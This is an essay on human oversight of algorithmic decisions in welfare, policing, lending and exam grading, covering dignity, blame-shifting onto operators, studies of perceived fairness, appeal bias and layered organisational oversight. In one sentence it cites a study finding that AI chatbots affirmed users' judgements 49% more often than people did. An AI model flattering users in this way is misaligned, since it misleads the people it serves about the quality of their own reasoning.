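Suppose a welfare agency stops a man's benefits because an algorithm has flagged him for fraud. He wants the right decision, but he may also want somebody to listen to him, treat him as more than a set of data, and take responsibility for the result. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that legal scholars connect human intervention with dignity for this reason. The man also usually can't switch to another agency, whereas he could switch banks.

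A monitor who changes only one decision in 100 can give him most of this. She can hear him out, consider his circumstances and explain why she is upholding the decision. But the hearing is a pretence unless she would change the decision if he gave her a good reason. Her low override rate doesn't prove that she wouldn't, because good reasons may be rare. Empathy, however, doesn't require any power over the decision. A clerk can be kind and patient while explaining a decision she cannot change, although her kindness may mean little to a man who has lost his income.

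These reasons support a narrower power than most monitors have. To give the man a hearing, the monitor must be able to act on what he tells her, but she does not need the power to override outputs on a hunch in cases where she has spoken to nobody.

Accountability can also go wrong if the monitor has too little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Green cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the organisation that designed or chose the technology. In 2018, a self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted the operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision, which was too late for anyone to take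 control. The operator could have been watching the road, but the company had given her a job in which people's attention predictably drifts.

Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated further before making an arrest, but he had not chosen to use such an unreliable system. Green would hold the leaders who adopted it responsible, and put less blame on staff for failing at a task that nobody had shown they could do.

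### What people subject to decisions want

Yurrita and colleagues studied how people judge such arrangements, using the example of a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out property. Several said an AI system could not let them argue their case, and that a civil servant would be more willing to understand the details. Almost all wanted to know which rule they had broken. Only three were interested in what people had done while designing the system.

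The researchers then showed 223 people online a description of the process. In one version, an AI system decided and the city sent a warning letter. In the other, the system flagged properties, and a civil servant evaluated each result and decided. Participants rated the version with a civil servant as more able, more benevolent and more honest. The average benevolence score was −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3, so on average participants rated neither version as benevolent.

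People who rated the official higher on ability and integrity also tended to see the whole process as fairer, but benevolence made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the other two ratings. This suggests that an official's friendliness may matter less to people's sense of fairness than seeming competent and principled.

Two earlier studies had found no significant difference when the person only supervised the system. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that people value a human who makes the decision more than one who watches for problems. But their study measured people's reactions differently from the earlier ones, so we can't be sure that the person's role explains the new result. It also did not vary how often the civil servant disagreed with the system, so it doesn't show how people would react if they learned that she almost never disagreed.

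The results also complicate defenses of human review on grounds other than accuracy. Participants thought human review was fairer partly because they believed a person and an AI system together were more capable than the system alone. In many of the experiments and field studies, the system alone did better. Some support for human review might therefore disappear if people knew its error rate.

### Who benefits from a hearing

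A right to appeal to a person could also increase unfairness, as the Psyche article argues. In 2020, the International Baccalaureate cancelled the final exams of about 175,000 students and estimated their grades from coursework and past data. Suppose every student could appeal to a human reviewer. Families with money and confidence would probably appeal more often, including some whose children deserved their low grades. If the reviewers wrongly raised those grades, appeals would add errors that favour the better-off. Appeals would also leave inflated grades in place, since students don't appeal against grades that are too high.

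The article therefore argues for a right to a well-made system, which an auditor or ombudsman would enforce by examining its overall error rate and whom the errors affect. This would do more for students who would never appeal. But even if an audit finds that 85% of fraud labels are false, an unemployed man still needs somebody to look at his case to find out whether his own label is false. An agency could reduce the bias in who gets a review by contacting everyone it is about to penalise, instead of waiting for the most determined to complain.

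### Moving the task to an organisation

An analyst with thousands of loan records can find a badly estimated risk, which an officer can't see in a single file, and correct it for all future applicants. Gaube and colleagues, who developed their framework at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, therefore divide oversight into three layers:

| Layer | What people do | Example in a hospital |
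|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct individual outputs | A radiologist changes a report on one patient's scan |
| Systemic | Look for patterns and change the system or the way people use it | A designer notices that performance is getting worse and retrains the software |
| Compliance | Enforce laws and contracts | A compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining |

The layers are supposed to pass information to each other. A radiologist who keeps finding the same mistake would correct it and report it, and a committee could then stop using the software for certain patients. Her overrides would become evidence about the system, so she would be useful even if some of them were wrong.

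Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the monitor's own expertise also depends on other people. Professionals learn by asking colleagues for advice and disagreeing with them. An officer who sees a precise-looking risk score may feel less need to ask anyone, and gradually become worse at judging the score. Banks also wants monitors to work with developers, for example by helping to choose and repair the data. Her essay is theoretical and does not test whether such contacts reduce errors. She cites a study in which AI chatbots affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, but this is weak evidence about the loan officer, because a credit score is not adjusted to please the person reading it.

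Dividing oversight among more people can leave nobody responsible. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring process and found this risk even though the process had only two official overseers. They conclude that an organisation must define each person's role clearly. They also applied the template to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises tested whether the template helped people think through an oversight arrangement, not whether it prevented harm.

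An organisation may also have reasons not to look for errors. Michigan's unemployment agency collected large penalties for fraud, and its revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million after it introduced MiDAS. An internal team might have been slow to ask whether the fraud was real. This is a good reason for outside auditors and for the public approval that Green proposes. It is also a reason to keep some individual review, because an official who meets the people accused may notice a problem her employer would prefer to ignore.

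### Facts and values

Evidence could settle several of these disagreements. A trial can show whether decisions in a particular job are better with a monitor or with the algorithm alone. A bank can record how often its program breaks down and test whether its officers notice. Researchers could also find out whether people still feel they have had a hearing when the monitor may change a decision only for certain reasons.

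Other disagreements would remain. Suppose everyone accepts that an officer corrects 60 errors and overturns 90 correct recommendations, but also gives each of 1,000 applicants a hearing. One person may think the hearings are worth 30 extra wrong decisions, and another may not. They may also disagree about whose losses matter most, since the 60 people she helps are not the people harmed by her 90 mistakes.

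Green's objection to police facial recognition is also about values. He would ban it even if the monitor corrected every false match, because he thinks the surveillance itself violates people's rights. A trial of the kind Walter proposes measures how well the monitor works, so it can't resolve that objection.

Where to place the burden of proof depends on both facts and values. Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until an agency shows otherwise. It could take nearly three years to find out whether a single loan officer's overrides help, and the bank has to decide whether she can keep overriding in the meantime. If she can, she may overturn many correct decisions before anyone knows. If she can't, the bank may turn away applicants she would have rightly approved, and it may never find out.
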